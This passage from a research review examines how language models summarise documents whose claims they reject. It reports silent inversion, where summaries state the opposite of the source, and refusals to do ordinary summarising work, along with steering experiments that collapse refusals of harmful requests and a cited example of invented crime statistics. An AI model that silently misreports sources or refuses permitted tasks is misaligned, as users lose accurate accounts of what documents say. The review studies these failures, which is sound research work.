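| Tulu-3 70B, final version | 31.4 | 64.8 | 19.4 | −0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3 | 58.0 | 32.7 | −0.3 |

Zahraei and colleagues attribute the near-zero gap on contested topics to models having no firm belief for the document to contradict. That may be part of the reason, but one of these documents claims that slavery gave enslaved people food, shelter and protection, and models are hardly neutral on that claim.

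The gap generally grew with model size. It more than tripled between the two Llama models, and more than doubled between the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo-3 after preference training. But size alone isn't enough to widen the gap. When Tulu-3 had been trained only on example answers, its gap was smaller at 70B (4.2 points) than at 8B (6.3 points). The study covers only three leading commercial models, and newer ones have since overtaken them all, so it can't show whether the trend continues.

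### Silent inversion

The most misleading kind of error is silent inversion, in which the summary states the opposite of the source without any sign of the change. One document reported a study's conclusion that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children, but GPT-4o's summary said the study had found no evidence of this. A reader of the summary would have no reason to suspect that the document was hostile to same-sex parents.

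The gap counts both silent inversions and open refusals as failures. The next table shows them separately for safety documents with claims that the models reject.

| Model | Faithful | Silently inverted | Openly refused | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 70B, after example answers | 90.9% | 6.2% | 0% | 2.9% |
| Tulu-3 70B, after preference training | 36.3% | 46.9% | 0% | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0% | 1.3% | 46.6% | 10.1% |

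Claude and the preference-trained Tulu-3 have similar gaps on safety topics, but most of Claude's comes from refusals. If refusals didn't count as failures, Claude's gap would fall from 58 points to about 11, while Tulu-3's would stay at 63. An open refusal may be unhelpful, but it doesn't misrepresent the document.

The scoring is also strict about wording. It counts "according to the document" as weakening a claim, although this is an ordinary way to attribute a claim to its source. A summary also fails if the next sentence starts with "However" and corrects the claim, but it passes if the same correction appears in a separate note. The gap therefore includes some departures that a reader could easily see.

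Asking the models to reason before summarising had mixed effects. The gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points for Llama-3.1 70B but shrank for all four Tulu-3 versions with preference training. After reasoning, Claude faithfully reported only 10.3% of the rejected claims and 42.4% of the accepted ones. The researchers had invented the studies, and Claude often correctly described the documents as fabricated, but it didn't produce the summary they asked for.

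When Zahraei and colleagues tested seven models on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, silent inversion occurred in only 2 of 4,592 responses. By the judge's standard, the models still misreported 37% to 46% of the posts when asked directly for a summary, mostly by making a claim sound less certain. When the models reasoned first, the average fell from 40.9% to 30.5%. The test included no matching posts with true claims, so these figures don't show how much of the misreporting was due to the misinformation. Tulu-3's inversion rate of 46.9% came from false claims stated in the confident language of an institution, and the Reddit results suggest that users should not expect such a high rate with everyday documents.

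The judge seems fairly reliable. On a sample of 100 summaries, its labels of faithful or unfaithful always matched the majority label from five human annotators. But the sample was small, and all the summaries came from one model.

### Preference training and safety examples

Tulu-3's developers released versions from successive stages of training, which show when the gap appeared. In Tulu-3 70B, the gap was 4.2 points after training on example answers. Preference training raised it to 31.2 points, and a final stage of reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged at 31.4.

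Zahraei and colleagues suggest that preference training teaches a model to avoid repeating harmful claims even when its task is to report them. To test this, they trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of Tulu-3's data and another on the same data without the examples in which the assistant refused, gave warnings or otherwise tried to avoid harm. They used a language model to identify those examples. The table shows the results after preference training.

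| | All data | Safety examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on safety topics | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| Gap on facts and maths | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Gap on contested topics | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| Gap on all topics | 21.8 | 20.2 |
| Score on safety tests | 80.1 | 48.4 |

They call safety training a primary cause of unfaithfulness on safety topics, but removing the safety examples closed less than a fifth of the faithfulness gap on those topics and lowered the model's safety score by 32 points. Some safety examples may have escaped the filter, but the result suggests that much of the gap has another cause. Dropping safety training also seems to sacrifice a lot of safety for a small gain in the faithfulness of summaries.

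A general preference for true statements could be one of those causes. Zahraei and colleagues used Tulu-3's reward model, which scores answers during training, to compare responses that were faithful to a document with responses that were not. On contested topics, it scored the faithful response higher in 97% of pairs. When the document made a false factual claim, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth, it did so in only 23%. A model trained on these scores would learn to correct a document's errors instead of reporting them.

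The responses in this comparison came from fixed templates. When the researchers used real model outputs on safety topics, they found no significant preference either way. They also caution that the results don't show whether the training data or the preference-training algorithm is the cause.

### Disclaimers as a way out

Zahraei and colleagues describe a "trilemma" between capability, alignment and faithfulness. Alignment here means the behaviour post-training is meant to teach, such as refusing harmful requests. If this were a true trilemma, no model could have all three.

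But under their scoring, a summary is still faithful if it reports the claim and adds a clearly separate disclaimer. A model could write, "The leaflet recommends that babies sleep on their stomachs. [Note: this is dangerous and contradicts medical advice.]" Both sentences are true, the first is faithful to the leaflet, and the second warns a parent who might act on it. So the conflict comes from how developers train models and isn't logically necessary. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, already added such disclaimers to 24.4% of its summaries of rejected safety claims.

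The researchers also told 15 models to report only what the document stated. This raised GPT-4o's faithfulness on claims it rejects from 78.6% to 96.1% and DeepSeek-V3's from 83.2% to 97.0%, so both models reported these claims almost as faithfully as claims they accept. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved only from 66.7% to 75.5%. GPT-4o still inverted some claims. When a document stated that any dose of nuclear radiation causes immediate death, GPT-4o reported that the study had refuted this.

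The instruction, which told models not to add any "knowledge, opinion, or judgment", made four of them less faithful. (The paper's text gives five, but its results show no change for one of them.) Gemma 3 12B lost the most because the instruction ruled out disclaimers. On documents about social prejudice, Gemma stopped adding disclaimers, and its faithfulness fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. An instruction that asked for disclaimers might have worked better, but Zahraei and colleagues didn't try one.

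They repeated the preference training of Tulu-3 8B with 1,119 pairs in which the better answer was a faithful summary of a rejected claim. This halved the gap, from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They didn't test the retrained model's safety or general ability, so we don't know whether the retraining made either worse.

Another experiment steered Gemma 3 27B along an internal direction that separates reporting a source from distancing oneself from it. This raised faithfulness from 76% to 93% on 100 documents, but the benefit collapsed at about twice the steering strength that worked best.

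Disclaimers have limits. A model with outdated knowledge may attach one to a correct document. Multiple-choice questions and forms with a single field for "study conclusion" leave no room for one. Disclaimers also deal with falsehood better than with offence. A summary of an abusive letter can mention that it contains racial slurs without repeating them, but a faithful translation of the whole letter has to reproduce them.

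### When a document is wrong

A model trained to follow its documents more closely will probably also repeat more of the errors in them. Tests differ on whether that counts as a failure. One question in *When to Trust Context* (2025) asks in which year a census recorded 35 people in the Iranian village of Lukhi. In one version, the accompanying passage gives 1966, but the test accepts only the true answer, 2006. Zhang and colleagues instead gave 39 open models altered documents and counted an answer as correct if it matched the document.

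A model that replies with only a year can't satisfy both standards. It could satisfy both by saying that the passage gives 1966 and then stating the correct year, but an automatic grader built to accept a single year might still mark this reply wrong.

Some datasets are designed to train models to follow a document even when it is false. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) describes one, made of documents altered to contradict what models learned in earlier training. This training helps when a document is more up to date than the model, but it would also make the model repeat false claims from a web page.

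Small models already often repeat errors from a passage they are given. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three of them on questions with a misleading passage. When they answered instead of abstaining, 59.6% of their answers repeated the planted error, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and only 4.3% were correct. With the correct passage, the same models answered 53% to 73% of the questions correctly.

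But models don't always follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) cites research in which models were more likely to ignore a document the more it differed from what they had learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found little sign of this in four of the five models it tested. Given a single document, they followed it about 94% to 100% of the time, however certain their own knowledge was.

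Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers alter documents. *Three Regimes* notes that swapping one name for another can leave a passage incoherent, which is a clue that something is wrong. It cites an earlier study in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. If fluency does make models more likely to follow a false passage, then a model that sticks more closely to its documents is most likely to repeat misinformation when it is well written.

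These rates describe how models respond to false documents, but they don't show how many more of the documents' errors models repeat after faithfulness training. To measure that, researchers would have to test a model before and after training, with both accurate and false documents. The benchmark in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) is suitable because it presents each question with no added context and with correct, misleading and irrelevant context. A test with only accurate documents can miss a model's failure to use them, because the model may still answer correctly. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) reports that models trained by distillation, where a small model learns from a stronger one, can give better answers while becoming less responsive to changes in the evidence.

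### Truthfulness and toxicity

There is much less evidence on whether training a model to be truthful changes how toxic it is. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured toxicity and truthfulness in four small models before and after training on a public dataset of human preferences. However, this training aimed at helpful and harmless answers in general, not specifically at truthfulness. Toxicity hardly changed, while accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 25% on average. The models' agreement with stereotypes rose from less than 40% to more than 80%.

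The researchers suspect that the models had learned to agree with users. The data also provided only a limited signal against toxicity, since Perspective scored 5.7% of the preferred answers as toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. These models are far smaller than current ones, and the result may depend on that dataset.

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that making a model more truthful can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. They steered Llama-3-8B away from an internal direction associated with false answers, and measured its accuracy on TruthfulQA and how often it complied with harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and StrongReject.

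| Steering strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | Complied, AdvBench | Complied, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At a strength of 2, accuracy rose by about one point and the model still refused nearly all harmful requests. Larger gains came with a collapse in refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to attention heads that contribute to both false answers and refusals, so weakening them reduces both. They propose a training method that protects the directions involved in refusal, and report that it preserves refusals without increasing hallucination.

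A model that refuses less isn't necessarily more truthful. The paper's example of a "truth-seeking" answer is a reply to a question about race and crime that the original model had refused to answer. The reply gives crime rates for several groups, including 3,444.6, 5,444.6 and 2,444.9 per 100,000 people. The repeated digits suggest that the model made the rates up.

*SteeringSafety* (2025), a set of tests for the side effects of steering, found that getting models to comply with harmful requests did not consistently make them more toxic. A model can help with a harmful request in polite language. Steering against hallucination usually had few side effects, but in two small models it caused large swings in measures of bias and political views. Steering against bias changed hallucination rates unpredictably in two models.

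### Steering several attributes at once

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce falsehood, toxicity and bias together in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. The usual method, adding a fixed amount along each attribute's direction, can overshoot. Suppose typical truthful text sits at 1 on some internal scale and the model is already at 0.8. Adding 1 takes it to 1.8, where its behaviour may be unpredictable. Their method measures the model's current position and adds only the 0.2 needed to reach the target.

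A second version of the method also handles overlapping directions by first transforming the space so that each attribute has its own axis. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B preferred the better of two answers on tests of each attribute.

| Method | Bias | Toxicity | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5% | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| Adding a fixed amount | 48.0% | 47.0% | 43.5% |
| Adding an amount tuned for each attribute | 59.0% | 81.0% | 54.0% |
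| Moving to a target | 72.0% | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| Moving to a target on separate axes | 69.5% | 95.0% | 78.5% |

Adding a fixed amount made all three results worse, while moving to a target improved them. The first technique was at fault, though testing it alone might have suggested that the three goals conflict. But the test involved one small model choosing between prepared answers, and a model that picks the better answer may still write toxic or false text of its own.

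*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) also finds that the details of the method matter. Simple addition worked reliably when each attribute was steered at a suitable strength and at the right layer of the model. The experiments covered the language of the reply, its conciseness and compliance with forbidden requests, so they don't directly address toxicity or truth.

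Separating the directions doesn't remove every conflict. Ogasawara and colleagues also tried to make Llama 2 7B less sycophantic without making it cold. Steering against sycophancy alone lowered the model's sycophancy score from 85 to 46, but also lowered its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Steering towards warmth at the same time, using separate axes, raised warmth to 43 but also raised sycophancy to 51.5.

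*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to sound warmer made more errors, especially when users stated a false belief. Lack of warmth isn't toxicity, and a warm answer can still be true, but a developer who trains a chatbot to be kinder to worried patients also needs to check whether it still corrects their mistakes.
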